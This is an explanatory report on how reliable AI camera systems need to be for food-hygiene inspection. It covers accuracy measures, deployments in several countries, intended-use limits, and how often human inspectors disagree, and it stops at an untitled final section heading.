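# Reliability Requirements for AI Vision in Food-Safety and Hygiene Inspection

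## Hygiene audits and the camera systems now used in them

Food hygiene inspection means checking kitchens, canteens and food factories against rules meant to stop food from making people ill. Until recently, this was done almost entirely by eye, by managers walking the floor, auditors on yearly visits and government inspectors arriving unannounced. Some large caterers and public authorities now also use cameras, with an AI model that searches the images for problems an inspector would record, such as uncovered hair, an open waste bin, a rat or a dirty worktop.

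When the model detects an apparent breach of a rule, the system sends an *alert*. The alert becomes a *finding* only after an authorised person confirms the breach and enters it in an audit or inspection record. Operators and news reports tend to use "violation" for both, so a count of violations may be a count of unchecked alerts.

### Internal checks, third-party audits and official inspections

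In an internal check, the business inspects itself. For example, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's "clean kitchen" campaign plan, *上海市推进餐饮服务领域“清洁后厨”行动工作方案* (2026), requires the city's restaurants to appoint a food safety manager who carries out self-checks and keeps the records. The manager's findings usually stay inside the firm.

In a third-party audit, an outside company, normally paid by the business, judges the site against a published standard. AIB International's *2027 Consolidated Standards for Inspection*, which apply from January 2027, sort findings into four levels: Minor Issues Noted, Improvement Needed, Serious and Unsatisfactory. A business can lose a certificate or a customer after a bad result, but the auditor cannot close the kitchen.

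An official inspection does carry that power, because it comes from the government body that enforces food law. The distinction is not always clear, though. The Shanghai plan, for example, lets regulators hire an outside body to assess restaurants on the state's behalf.

Official rules also vary from place to place. The United States has no single rulebook for restaurants. The federal Food and Drug Administration's *Food Code* (2022) is a model that state and local governments may adopt. According to the law firm DLA Piper's bulletin *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026), 21 states had adopted the 2022 edition when a newer one came out in September 2026. A restaurant chain that installs one camera system in several states may therefore need it to apply several versions of the same rule.

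### HACCP and good hygiene practice

Most formal food-safety management follows a method called HACCP, short for hazard analysis and critical control point. The certification body APCER lists its seven principles, which a kitchen cooking chicken could apply as follows. The kitchen identifies the hazard, Salmonella in the raw meat, and treats cooking, the step that controls it, as a critical control point. It sets a critical limit, such as a core temperature of 75 °C, and monitors the temperature, for example with a probe thermometer in every batch. It decides in advance on a corrective action for any batch that falls short, such as cooking it longer or throwing it away. It keeps records of all this, and someone periodically verifies that the system works, for instance by testing the thermometer and reviewing the logs.

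Wearing a hairnet has no critical limit of this sort. It is one of the good hygiene practices, the everyday measures that support any HACCP plan. Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022) is the international reference text for these practices, and third-party auditors such as TÜV NORD (2025) certify businesses against it. The text counts failure to follow a hygiene procedure as a deviation, just like a missed critical limit, so uncovered hair still calls for corrective action. However, it gives some practices more weight than others. For example, cleaning a surface that touches ready-to-eat food deserves more attention than cleaning a wall or ceiling.

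Kitchen cameras are mostly used to detect lapses in good hygiene practice, because they can show dress, dirt and pests but not the inside of a chicken breast. Codex Alimentarius distinguishes monitoring (planned observations that show whether a control is holding) from verification (further checks that show whether it has worked as intended). A camera used all day to detect staff without head coverings is a monitoring tool. If an auditor accepts its log in place of a visit, the camera is also being used for verification, and no independent check remains to catch its mistakes.

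### What a finding can lead to

A single missing hair restraint often has very little consequence. Florida's inspectors treat it as a "general" violation, and Florida Food Safety's *FDACS Citation 2-402.11*, a web page of such citations, includes a Miami shop where the managers handed out hair restraints during the visit and the inspector marked the violation corrected on site. The instructions for the US model inspection form (FDA, 2022) emphasize what they call risk factors, the practices that most often contribute to outbreaks: unsafe food sources, wrong holding temperatures, inadequate cooking, contaminated equipment and poor personal hygiene.

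In Shanghai, the regulator first orders a business to fix problems by a deadline. A business that refuses or does a poor job faces penalties under the national Food Safety Law. One with serious hazards faces suspension and can lose its licence, and one that breaks the law three times within a year also risks closure. If an alert system feeds into this process, its errors can accumulate on an honest restaurant's record and seriously harm the business.

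### One missing hairnet, from camera to escalation

Suppose a cook starts chopping vegetables bareheaded. The written rule on hair may be long. The Hawaii Department of Health (2025), for example, summarises the state's rule as covering hats, hair nets, beard restraints and clothing over body hair. Someone first has to turn the rule into a check item, which is one rule worded so that it can be answered for a given scene, such as "every food handler's hair is covered".

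The camera must also have the cook in view. Chinese state television found in October 2026 that many takeaway kitchens had pointed their public cameras at floors and walls. ITHome's *摄像头对墙对地，央视揭部分外卖“明厨亮灶”形同虚设* relays the case of a top-ranked shop in Changsha whose camera showed a few cartons and some table legs, while reporters who visited found greasy walls, uncovered ingredients and rats. No model could have raised an alert about that kitchen's staff from that footage. ITHome's *央视曝光外卖“明厨亮灶”造假，湖北、云南等地核查处置* reports that regulators in Wuhan then opened cases against the local shops named in the broadcast and pressed the platforms to take them offline.

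Next, software cuts the video into still images, called frames, and passes some of them to the model. *FoodMonitor* (Xu, Shui and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on footage from canteens and other commercial kitchens, used one frame a second. That rate is enough to catch a cook who works bareheaded for ten minutes, but it may miss one who briefly wipes their nose with a hand. If the model judges that a cook's hair is uncovered, the system sends an alert, ideally one that gives the time and camera and includes a clip.

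Someone should then review the alert. *IRCTC reinforces its AI monitoring system to ensure hygiene and quality* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes an official as saying that, in the kitchens that supply India's trains, the system messages the kitchen manager as soon as it detects a problem. The official also describes a typical false alarm, in which a cook's hairnet has ridden up slightly and the system treats it as missing. A manager who looks at the picture can dismiss that alert in seconds. If the hair is uncovered and an authorised person records the breach, the alert becomes a finding.

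Corrective action follows, most obviously a hairnet for the cook. Under Codex Alimentarius, it also includes dealing with any food the lapse has affected and keeping the lapse from happening again. A single frame showing the cook's head covered cannot confirm either. If nobody acts, the case escalates to a person with more authority or a more serious procedure. The Indian official says that unresolved cases escalate and that action against the person responsible comes within two hours. At that speed, the quality of the review matters a good deal.

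### How the two kinds of model work

A detector is a vision model trained to locate a fixed set of object types. Engineers draw and label a box around every hairnet, bare head or rodent in a large set of kitchen images, then adjust the model until its boxes match theirs. For each new frame, the detector outputs a list of labelled boxes, each with its coordinates and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Separate, ordinary code applies the hygiene rules to this list. It might send an alert when a box labelled "head" has no "hairnet" box over it in eight frames out of ten. Detectors are fast and cheap to run, but adding a rule about jewellery requires new images and more training.

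A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so an operator can give it the rules in writing. Xu and colleagues gave each model the frames from a one-minute clip and a document listing 27 check items in eight categories, from hair coverage and mask position to bin lids and standing water. The model had to return every breach it could find. For a dirty floor, it had to name only the rule category and describe the lapse in a sentence, while for a bare head it also had to supply at least ten timed boxes around the person concerned.

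A busy manager can use a sentence more easily than a list of coordinates, but the sentence can be fluent and wrong. Xu and colleagues saw some models attach a breach to the wrong person and others pick the right person but misname the breach. Companies are adopting the approach despite these errors. The Chinese delivery company Meituan launched a model of this type for food safety in April 2025 and announced an upgrade in March 2026 that it says will cut cost and delay, according to GMT8 Press' *Meituan upgrades "Star Pupil" large model* (2026).

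### Four measures of accuracy

Four numbers describe the performance of any model a kitchen uses. In an invented example, a system examines 1,000 one-minute clips, each showing one cook, and careful reviewers have established which cooks had uncovered hair.

| | Hair uncovered | Hair covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alert | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

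*Sensitivity*, called recall in machine learning, is the share of real breaches that the system flags (45 of 50, or 90%). *Specificity* is the share of compliant cases that it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct (45 of 140, or about 32%). *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that contain a real breach (50 of 1,000, or 5%).

So a system that is right nine times in ten about both kinds of cook still produces two false alerts for every true one. The reason is that compliant cooks far outnumber the others, and a tenth of a large number swamps nine tenths of a small one. In general:

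precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a stricter kitchen, where only 1% of clips show uncovered hair, the same system's precision falls to one correct alert in twelve. In a laxer kitchen, where the prevalence is 30%, precision rises to 79% with no change to the model. If a vendor quotes precision without the prevalence behind it, a buyer therefore learns little about how the system will perform in their own kitchens.

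Published scores often cover only part of the table. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026), which tests eight general-purpose vision-language models on food safety and three other fields, reports sensitivity, also called recall, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. F1 is about 0.47 in the example above, and its calculation leaves out the 855 cooks whom the system correctly did not flag. The Indian railway caterer's "effective error rate" of about 10% appears to measure false alerts, so it does not show how many bare heads the cameras missed.

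### Who uses these systems in 2026

The systems differ a good deal in who receives the alert, and this affects how serious a mistake is. A kitchen manager can dismiss a false alert after glancing at a clip, whereas a regulator may open a case against the business.

Zhejiang province, in eastern China, has tried sending alerts to managers and to regulators. In 2019 the city of Shaoxing piloted cameras that, according to VentureBeat, recognised 18 kinds of risk, including smoking and phone use, and four good habits, such as hand washing. Managers received alerts about individual workers through a phone app. Today the province requires takeaway kitchens to show live video, and AI alerts go to regulators, who text the merchant to correct the problem. ITHome's *AI 自动识别后厨违规行为，浙江 19.5 万家外卖商家接入系统* puts the number of merchants at 195,000 and the coverage of AI-capable cameras at 97.3%. A provincial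 official, Shao Huiqun, credits the remote supervision with cutting the share of kitchens that fail on hygiene from more than 28% to 3.9%. The drop may well reflect cleaner kitchens, but a failure rate also falls when cameras capture less or staff learn where the cameras point, and the official's figure cannot separate these causes.

Shanghai's programme, called "AI bright kitchen", is part of a three-year plan to automate the catering trade. Five city departments issued the plan in November 2025, and the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Shanghai unveils action plan to build intelligent catering hub* (2025) summarises it. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0838号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to a member of the city's legislature, states that the programme aims to monitor cleanliness, staff practice and intruding foreign matter around the clock. The regulator's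 clean-kitchen plan gives missing masks, open bins and pests as examples, and describes online warnings followed by on-site action. It encourages kitchens to link their cameras to the regulator's systems but does not specify who must receive an alert first.

Fang Yongxin, the legislator who prompted that reply, is also president of the delivery platform Taobao Shangou. According to Huanqiu's *方永新代表建议升级“AI+明厨亮灶*, the platform's AI makes more than ten billion kitchen checks a year, and 90% of merchants do not repeat a problem within three months of a first reminder. These figures come from the platform, and if it also uses its AI to count repeats, any repeat the AI misses would look like an improvement.

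India's state-owned railway caterer, IRCTC, has 2,394 cameras in more than 800 kitchens. They are used to detect nine types of lapse, including missing hairnets and gloves, mopping and wiping failures, rodents, flies and cockroaches. Kitchen managers get the alerts. Rediff reports that the system also raises automated tickets for contractors to act on, and that teams of four or more watch a single dashboard in shifts from a "war room" in Delhi.

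In July 2026 the vendor IT Imperial announced that it had finished the first stage of a system at a large Moscow plant that cooks for the city's public hospitals (CNews, *Искусственный интеллект начал круглосуточно контролировать безопасность производства питания для московских больниц*). The system covers more than ten processes, including protective clothing, the order of hand sanitising and the separation of raw from finished food. It compares sequences of actions with the plant's procedures, and when something deviates it saves a clip and notifies the specialists responsible. IT Imperial expects the pilot to make control faster and more objective, but gives no measurements.

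Dubai's restaurant cameras are still at the planning stage. At a conference in November 2026, Naseem Mohammed Rafee, a senior official at Dubai Municipality, told reporters that cameras across restaurant premises would let businesses correct faults before an inspector visits or considers a fine. Khaleej Times' *Dubai restaurants to face AI food safety checks* (2026) does not list what the cameras will look for. The city's other new tool, IntelSPECT, analyses customer reviews for mentions of food poisoning or pests and does not use video. At the same conference, a consultant, Fahed Bizzari, demonstrated image analysis that had picked out a mop in a kitchen sink. Khaleej Times' *Dirty kitchens to disease outbreaks* (2026) reports that, in the arrangement Bizzari described, the owner gets a message the first time a problem is found, and the case escalates if the problem keeps recurring.

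## Deciding which rules a camera may judge and what its output may trigger

A buyer has to decide what the system is for before testing its accuracy, because the consequences of a mistake depend on who receives the alert and what they do with it. An *intended-use statement* of about a page records this decision. It lists the sites, cameras, check items and exclusions, as well as who receives the output and what action that person may take.

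Xu and Lu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Computer Vision for Food Inspection*, review studies of food products and packages, and argue that the intended use should be defined before the model is chosen. Similar models can do jobs that need different tests. A machine that trims bruises from fruit needs a good estimate of each bruise's area, while one that removes foreign objects needs high sensitivity for given sizes and materials, and its owner needs proof that it threw out the right item. A buyer who waits for the test scores before defining the job will also be tempted to define it as whatever the system did well.

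The entry for sites should name the rulebook in force at each site, because US states use different editions of the Food Code. The 2026 edition, for example, adds an exception allowing double gloving in specific circumstances, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes 2026 Food Code* (2026).

Camera positions and resolution limit what the system can check. Suppose an image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a four-metre worktop, so that each pixel spans about 2 mm. A cook's head is then about 80 pixels across, which is probably enough to look for a hairnet. A ring 4 mm wide spans only two pixels, which is too few to tell a plain band, which the Food Code allows, from a ring with a stone, which it does not.

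Exclusions matter because people tend to read an empty log as a pass. Xu and Lu treat a blocked or unusable image as uninspected, never as a negative result. If steam covers the lens for an hour, the log should show an *abstention*, an entry recording that the system made no judgment and why.

### Sorting rules by what a camera can see

In its procedures for standardising retail inspectors, FDA (2025) expects them to watch staff at work, take food temperatures, test sanitiser with chemical strips, ask managers about sick employees and read records. A kitchen camera can only do the first of these. The table sorts some provisions of the Food Code (FDA, 2022) by how far watching can show whether a kitchen complies.

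| Group | Food Code provisions |
|---|---|
| Visible in one image | Hair restraints for people working with exposed food; no jewellery on hands or arms except a plain ring; clean equipment stored at least 15 cm above the floor; clear access to the handwashing sink |
| Visible only over time | Handwashing between raw and ready-to-eat food, and before putting on gloves; at least 20 seconds of washing, in a set order from first rinse to drying |
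| Inferable only from a proxy | Clean hands; clean outer clothing; clean and sanitised food-contact surfaces |
| Not visible | Poultry cooked to 74 °C; hot food held at 57 °C or above and cold food at 5 °C or below; staff illness; freezing records for fish served raw |

Even a rule in the first row can depend on facts the image doesn't show. The hair rule exempts counter staff who serve only drinks and wrapped food, and waiting staff who pose minimal risk, so a bareheaded person near the till may be complying. The simplest remedy is to check only people at the preparation bench.

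The rule against bare-hand contact with ready-to-eat food is hard to judge from a single image because it has exceptions. A cook may add chopped tomatoes by hand to a meatless stew that will then cook to at least 63 °C. Some kitchens also have the regulator's prior approval for bare-hand contact, backed by written procedures. An image of a cook touching tomatoes shows neither the temperature the stew will reach nor whether the kitchen has approval.

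To check handwashing after raw meat, the system has to detect a cook handling the meat, recognise the same cook at the sink and track what they touch next. It raises an alert when it detects no wash between the two tasks. If the cook used a second sink outside the camera's view, the alert is false even though the model interpreted every frame correctly.

A kitchen needs other instruments for the last row. Even a thermal camera would not measure core temperature, and Xu and Lu point out that surface temperature does not necessarily show what has happened inside the food. A camera might read the date label on a tub of salad, but it cannot confirm that someone prepared the salad on the day the label implies.

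### Why a clean-looking surface may not be safe

Of these rules, surface cleanliness is the one where it is easiest to overstate what a camera can judge. An ordinary camera records the colour, texture and shape visible in reflected light, and bacteria may alter none of these. Xu and Lu note that a food product can look acceptable and still contain a hazard with no visible sign. They do not discuss worktops, but the same limit applies because the camera measures the same properties. For example, wiping a worktop with a cloth wet with raw chicken juice can make it look cleaner while adding Salmonella.

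A visual sign can still be useful if someone has tested how well it indicates the hazard. Xu and Lu require a separate test for each claim. An irregular seal does not establish that a package leaks, and visible mould does not show the concentration of toxin in the grain. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to claim that a bench is free of contamination would have to compare images with laboratory tests of the same benches, not just with the judgments of people who looked at the images.

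Cameras can help find bacteria, but only as part of a laboratory method. In one study that Xu and Lu describe, researchers prepared and plated samples, incubated them for three hours and imaged the tiny colonies. The system found 123 of 133 colonies and made seven false detections. A model trained on bacteria alone had mistaken food debris for bacteria 24.2% of the time. This task was very different from inspecting a chopping board with a ceiling camera, because the researchers photographed colonies they had grown for the purpose.

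Visible grease is good evidence that a bench needs cleaning, but a bench with no visible grease may still have contamination that no ordinary camera could show. The check item should therefore be "no food residue is visible on the bench", and nobody should shorten it to "bench clean" in a report. Sanitising needs its own check, with test strips for chemical solutions and thermometers or heat-sensitive tape for hot-water dishwashers.

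### Four uses and the cost of a mistake in each

An alert can prompt staff to fix something, help decide where to inspect, become a draft audit finding or support enforcement. Each of these uses has more serious consequences than the one before, so fewer mistakes are tolerable.

When breaches are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts, and the harm they do depends on what an alert triggers. In an example from Xu and Lu, a system with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks 100,000 items, of which 0.1% are defective, and flags 99 defects and 999 good items. If the items were video clips from kitchens, a manager who took ten seconds to dismiss each false alert would spend less than three hours on all 999, but opening a case against a business for each one would do serious harm.

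Errors do the least harm when the camera's output is used as a *prompt to staff*. A false alert takes only a moment to check, but managers who receive too many start to ignore the true ones. A miss usually leaves the kitchen no worse off than it would be without the camera, unless the manager has stopped checking the kitchen in person because the camera is there.

When a chain or regulator uses alerts to *choose where to inspect*, false alerts send inspectors to decent kitchens. If the number of inspectors is fixed, this leaves less time for worse kitchens. A miss pushes a bad kitchen down the list. The greatest danger is uneven camera coverage between sites, because a kitchen whose camera points at the floor will produce few alerts however poor its hygiene. Hours without a usable view should therefore count as a reason to visit. Inspectors should also visit some kitchens chosen at random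 to find out what the cameras are missing.

A *draft audit finding* is an accusation sent to an auditor, who may be busy and inclined to approve it. If the draft is wrong and the auditor does not check the clip, the business is held responsible for a breach it did not commit. The draft must also cite the right rule, and inspectors already have FDA's *Guide 3-B Instructions for Marking the Food Establishment Inspection Report* (2022) for matching breaches to rules. A missed breach matters more here than in a staff prompt, because people who rely on the audit may take its absence from the report as evidence of compliance.

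False alerts and missed violations both do the most harm when a camera's output is used for enforcement. A false alert that no one checks can lead to a fine or, under Shanghai's three-breach rule, help to close a business. A missed violation can leave a dangerous kitchen open and apparently cleared by the regulator, especially if the regulator has cut its visits because the cameras are running.

In quality grading, where a mistake might mean a bruised apple in the wrong box, Xu and Lu accept pricing every error and choosing the cheapest mix. For safety, they would first rule out any action that breaks a hazard-control requirement or legal limit, and only then compare the costs of the remaining actions. A canteen could weigh cost when deciding how many false hairnet alerts to tolerate, but it could not serve undercooked chicken to save on labour.

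A system can move from a mild use to a severe one without any change to the model. In the Indian railway kitchens, a message to the manager can lead to action against the person responsible within two hours. The intended-use statement should therefore name the actions an alert may *not* trigger as well as those it may.

### The case for automatic judgement and the case against

Operators and authorities, such as those in Shanghai and Dubai, have a strong argument for using cameras between visits. If a canteen runs ten hours a day for 250 days a year, a four-hour annual audit covers less than 0.2% of its working time, and staff know that the auditor is in the room. Even a skilled inspector misses things that happen at the wrong moment. FDA's procedures tell inspectors to ask employees to alert them when a dish finishes cooking, and to ask about any preparation they could not observe.

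The argument for removing human review is mostly about volume. If each of the 195,000 takeaway merchants on Zhejiang's system produced one alert a day and each alert took 30 seconds to review, the province would need about 200 full-time reviewers. At ten alerts a day, it would need 2,000. If an authority requires a person to review every alert, it may build up a huge backlog in which real breaches go unexamined. Automatic judgements could then protect more diners than human review, even if they are somewhat inaccurate.

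Bittsánszky, Bilicki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods*, agree that digital systems can monitor more often, shorten response times and keep a time-stamped record. They consider it defensible now to use them for *prescreening*, in which the system picks out cases and a person decides what to do about them. In a slaughterhouse, for example, an alert might direct an inspector to one carcass or trigger another sample.

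They find the evidence weaker for automatic compliance classification, in which the system's output is itself the verdict. They do not call it impossible, but they object that published studies have not yet shown robust results across several sites, proper error tracking or transparent governance. They are most critical of systems that would issue such verdicts with no continuous comparison against a reference method, no rules for updating the model and no fallback when it fails. Their five levels of evidence run from laboratory demonstrations to auditable decision support, and they reserve the top level for systems with documented human oversight.

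This judgement comes from experts who read the literature selectively, without formally scoring each study for bias, and it covers meat, milk, eggs and seafood in processing plants. Kitchens seem unlikely to be easier. Bittsánszky and colleagues warn that lighting, camera placement and processing speed affect results in slaughterhouses. Kitchens also have steam, clutter and cooks who block one another from the camera's view.

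The argument about gaps is also stronger for some rules than for others. In slides on its 2022 study of retail delis, FDA (2026) reports that the delis were best at avoiding bare-hand contact and at cooking raw animal foods to the required temperature. They needed better control of handwashing, hot holding and cold holding. A camera that monitors handwashing all day could therefore fill a gap, although handwashing is one of the harder things for a camera to judge. Holding temperatures must be measured with a probe or sensor. Hairnets are far easier for a camera to judge, but monitoring them constantly does little to address the weaknesses FDA found.

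On present evidence, Bittsánszky and colleagues have the stronger argument in the dispute over automatic verdicts. An authority can handle the volume problem without such verdicts. It can let the system send prompts and rank kitchens automatically, since mistakes there do little harm, and save its reviewers for the much smaller number of alerts that might become findings. The authority could later give the system more autonomy on a narrow check item if trials at many sites showed that reviewers almost never overturned its alerts on that item and independent checks found few misses.

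### An intended-use statement for a canteen chain

The following statement is for an invented chain of 40 office canteens in one US state.

| Entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Sites | All 40 canteens, under the state's adopted version of the 2022 Food Code |
| Cameras | Two fixed cameras per kitchen, one facing the preparation bench and one facing the main handwashing sink, from opening to closing |
| Check items | (1) Everyone preparing exposed food at the bench wears a hair restraint. (2) Nothing blocks the handwashing sink. (3) Anyone who handles raw meat at the bench goes to the handwashing sink before touching ready-to-eat food. (4) No food residue is visible on the bench at closing time. |
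| Exclusions | Temperatures, illness, records, jewellery and bare-hand contact; freedom from contamination; people away from the bench; any period without a usable view, which the log records as "not judged" |
| User | The shift manager for individual alerts; the chain's hygiene manager for clips and weekly totals |
| Permitted action | Items 1 to 4: a prompt to the shift manager. Items 1, 2 and 4: help in choosing which canteens to visit. Items 1 and 2: a draft internal audit finding, which the hygiene manager confirms or rejects after watching the clip. |
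| Forbidden action | Disciplining staff on an alert alone; sending alerts automatically to a regulator or outside auditor; cutting temperature checks or visits because the log is empty |

Item 3 is worded "goes to the handwashing sink" because the chain has not shown that its camera can judge the wash itself. An alert under this item can lead only to a prompt, since the cook may have washed at another sink. The chain also leaves these alerts out of the weekly totals, because a canteen that cooks more raw meat gives the system more chances to raise one and could look worse for that reason alone.

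Item 4 can help choose which kitchens to visit, but it cannot produce a draft finding, because a shadow or a scratch on old steel may look like residue. A person on site can check by wiping the surface with a cloth. If the hygiene manager later wants findings from item 3, the chain will have to cover every handwashing sink, test whether the system can follow one cook between cameras, and issue a new statement before anyone acts on the results.

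## Setting the correct answers when inspectors disagree

The canteen chain has settled what its cameras may check, but not who decides whether a particular cook's hair was uncovered. Sensitivity, specificity and precision all compare the system's answers with *reference labels*, the answers an evaluator treats as correct. If inspectors disagree about those answers, the scores mean little. Suppose a test includes 20 clips of a cook in a cap with a long ponytail hanging below it. A strict inspector calls this a breach and a lenient one accepts it. If the system flags all 20 clips, every alert is correct under the strict inspector's labels and false under the lenient inspector's.

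Trained inspectors disagree more often than most people would expect. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in and around Seattle.

### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

In 2014 the health department for Seattle and King County began working with Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, to find out whether inspectors would become more consistent if they reviewed one another's work. The team randomly assigned half of the food inspection staff to peer review, while the other half carried on as before (Ho, 2017, *Does Peer Review Work?*). For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer-review group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, explained the ground rules in a conference talk (Elias, 2017, *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*). She said the pairs visited full-service restaurants outside either inspector's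 own area and took turns to lead. Each inspector scored the kitchen separately before the two compared forms, and the whole group met weekly to discuss the items that caused the most trouble.

*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that paired inspectors cited major code items differently in 60% of inspections, although both saw the same conditions. Ho recounts that two inspectors in one restaurant saw Caesar dressing made with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation.

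Two inspectors' forms can differ in 60% of inspections even if the inspectors rarely disagree about any one rule, because a form has many items and a single difference is enough to make two forms disagree. For example, if two inspectors differ on each of 25 items only 3.6% of the time, and the differences are independent, their forms will differ in 60% of inspections. *Supplemental Appendix* (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021) breaks down 378 joint inspections by item, and in its chart the pairs disagreed on no item in more than about 14% of visits. Among items that inspectors cited equally often, the odds of agreement were about 1.8 times as high for critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness, as for the rest. An evaluator should therefore measure disagreement separately for each check item, because a figure for the whole form is a poor guide to how often inspectors disagree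 about one item, such as hairnets.

The sources differ somewhat on what the inspectors disagreed about. The health department's blog post *Two heads are better than one* (Public Health Insider, 2016) emphasises that the inspectors generally agreed on the risks but differed in how they documented violations. Ho describes wider disagreement, including over how serious a risk was and how the code applied to it. Both kinds of disagreement cause problems for anyone who needs labels. For example, if an inspector notices a problem, coaches the cook and writes nothing down, the report looks the same as one from a clean kitchen.

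To measure the effect of peer review, Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups had carried out on their own. Peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17% to 19%. The increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the differences between inspectors narrowed. Ho and Elias describe the remaining variability as substantial.

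The trial is strong evidence that discussing disagreements makes inspectors more consistent, but weaker evidence that they became more accurate, because nobody had independent correct answers to check the extra citations against. The county nevertheless made peer review permanent. Elias estimates that peer review doubles the time each inspector spends on standardisation and quality assurance, from 48 to 96 hours a year.

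### Why past inspection reports make poor labels

Old inspection reports reflect the habits of the inspectors who wrote them as well as the state of the kitchens, so a developer cannot avoid this work by matching the reports with old footage. Ho notes that in New York, which assigned inspectors to restaurants at random, some inspectors gave an average of 15 violation points and others an average of 50, at a time when 28 points meant failure. Ashwood and colleagues found that after King County moved its inspectors to new areas between 2013 and 2014, the inspectors' average scores stayed close to what they had been before.

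The number of violations reported also depends on whether the inspector has visited before. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) analysed 426,831 inspections of Florida restaurants from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than returning inspectors. Jin and Lee attribute the gap to two effects. Restaurants learn to fix what their regular inspector cares about, so a new inspector with other priorities finds more. Inspectors also seem to look harder on a first visit. After adjusting for differences in inspectors' standards, a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

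A canteen's regular auditor may be the wrong person to label its footage, because they may have stopped noticing some breaches. An evaluator using their labels would then count the system's correct alerts about those breaches as false alarms.

Inspectors also report differently when their reports have greater consequences. After King County began posting ratings at restaurants in 2017, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations. But a separate team of contractors observed the kitchens without reporting to the operators, and their observations showed no appreciable drop in risks. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings had made inspectors less strict. People who label test footage should therefore know that nobody will use their answers to penalise a kitchen.

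### How FDA qualifies an inspector

Florida's inspectors varied this much even though each received at least 120 hours of training in the first year and an FDA check every three years. Agencies can still limit how far an inspector may depart from an agreed standard. FDA's May 2025 procedures set such limits in detail for experienced inspectors who will go on to train or qualify colleagues.

The candidate inspects eight establishments within 12 months alongside an FDA employee called the *standard*, who acts as the reference inspector. The candidate leads each visit and marks every item as in compliance, out of compliance, not observed or not applicable. The standard then circles the incorrect marks, discusses them with the candidate and has the final say on which provision of the code applies. Failing to look can also count as a disagreement. If a candidate could have taken a hamburger's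 cooking temperature but did not, and marked the item "not observed", the standard may mark it "S", which adds one to the tally.

| Part of the form | Items | Most disagreements at one site | Most over eight sites | Most over six sites, for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors and the measures that control them | 62 | 12 | 50 | 37 |
| Good retail practices | 27 | 5 | 32 | 24 |

These totals correspond to average agreement of about 90% on the risk items and 85% on good retail practices. In FDA's worked example, a candidate with 9, 12, 12, 5, 2, 2, 3 and 1 disagreements on the risk items at eight sites passes with a total of 46. Another, with 12, 12 and 13, fails at the third site.

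FDA also assesses four other performance areas. Candidates must show they can apply HACCP, for instance by checking a site's records and agreeing with the standard on at least eight of nine answers. The other three areas are equipment, communication and the ability to focus an inspection on the greatest risks. A candidate who needs improvement in these three can still qualify, but must fix the problem before renewing the three-year certificate.

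A test for a camera system could keep much of this. The system and a reference inspector should judge the same scene. The evaluator should limit disagreements at each site as well as in total, because a good average can hide one kitchen where the system fails badly. The "S" rule is also worth keeping, so the evaluator should count an abstention as a disagreement if the camera had a clear view.

Other parts of the FDA exercise don't carry over to an AI system. A camera can only capture images, so a pass would cover only the system's own check items. FDA wants candidates to learn during the exercise, so the evaluator coaches them between visits. That coaching would have to be dropped for a model, because engineers who adjusted it after every kitchen would be testing eight slightly different models. FDA also accepts only candidates with at least a year of full-time inspection experience or 100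 inspections in the past three years. Eight visits may be enough to confirm the ability of someone with that record, which a new model lacks.

Counting disagreements has another weakness, which matters more when testing a machine than a person. Suppose each of the eight kitchens breaks five of the 62 risk rules. A system that marked every rule as met would have only 40 disagreements, so it would pass without finding a single breach. The standard would soon notice a person doing this, but someone evaluating a machine only by its total would miss it.

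### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for the agreement that would occur by chance. In an invented example, two inspectors check the same 100 clips for uncovered hair. Each flags ten clips, but they have only five in common.

| | Inspector B flags | Inspector B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
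| Inspector A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The inspectors agree on 90 of the 100 clips, but they would have agreed on about 82 if each had flagged ten at random. Both would have flagged about 1% of the clips (0.1 × 0.1), and both would have passed about 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

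A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.44, the inspectors reached less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If an evaluator used Inspector A's answers as the reference labels, Inspector B's sensitivity and precision would each be only 50%. A buyer who required 90% sensitivity from a machine against those labels would be requiring it to reproduce Inspector A's personal habits.

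Kappa depends on how common breaches are, so reports should include the full table with it. If each inspector had flagged 50 clips and 45 of those were the same, they would still have agreed on 90 of the 100 clips, but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa also doesn't show whether the inspectors are right, since two inspectors who both forget to check beards will agree perfectly about them.

### ChatGPT and the auditors in three Indonesian kitchens

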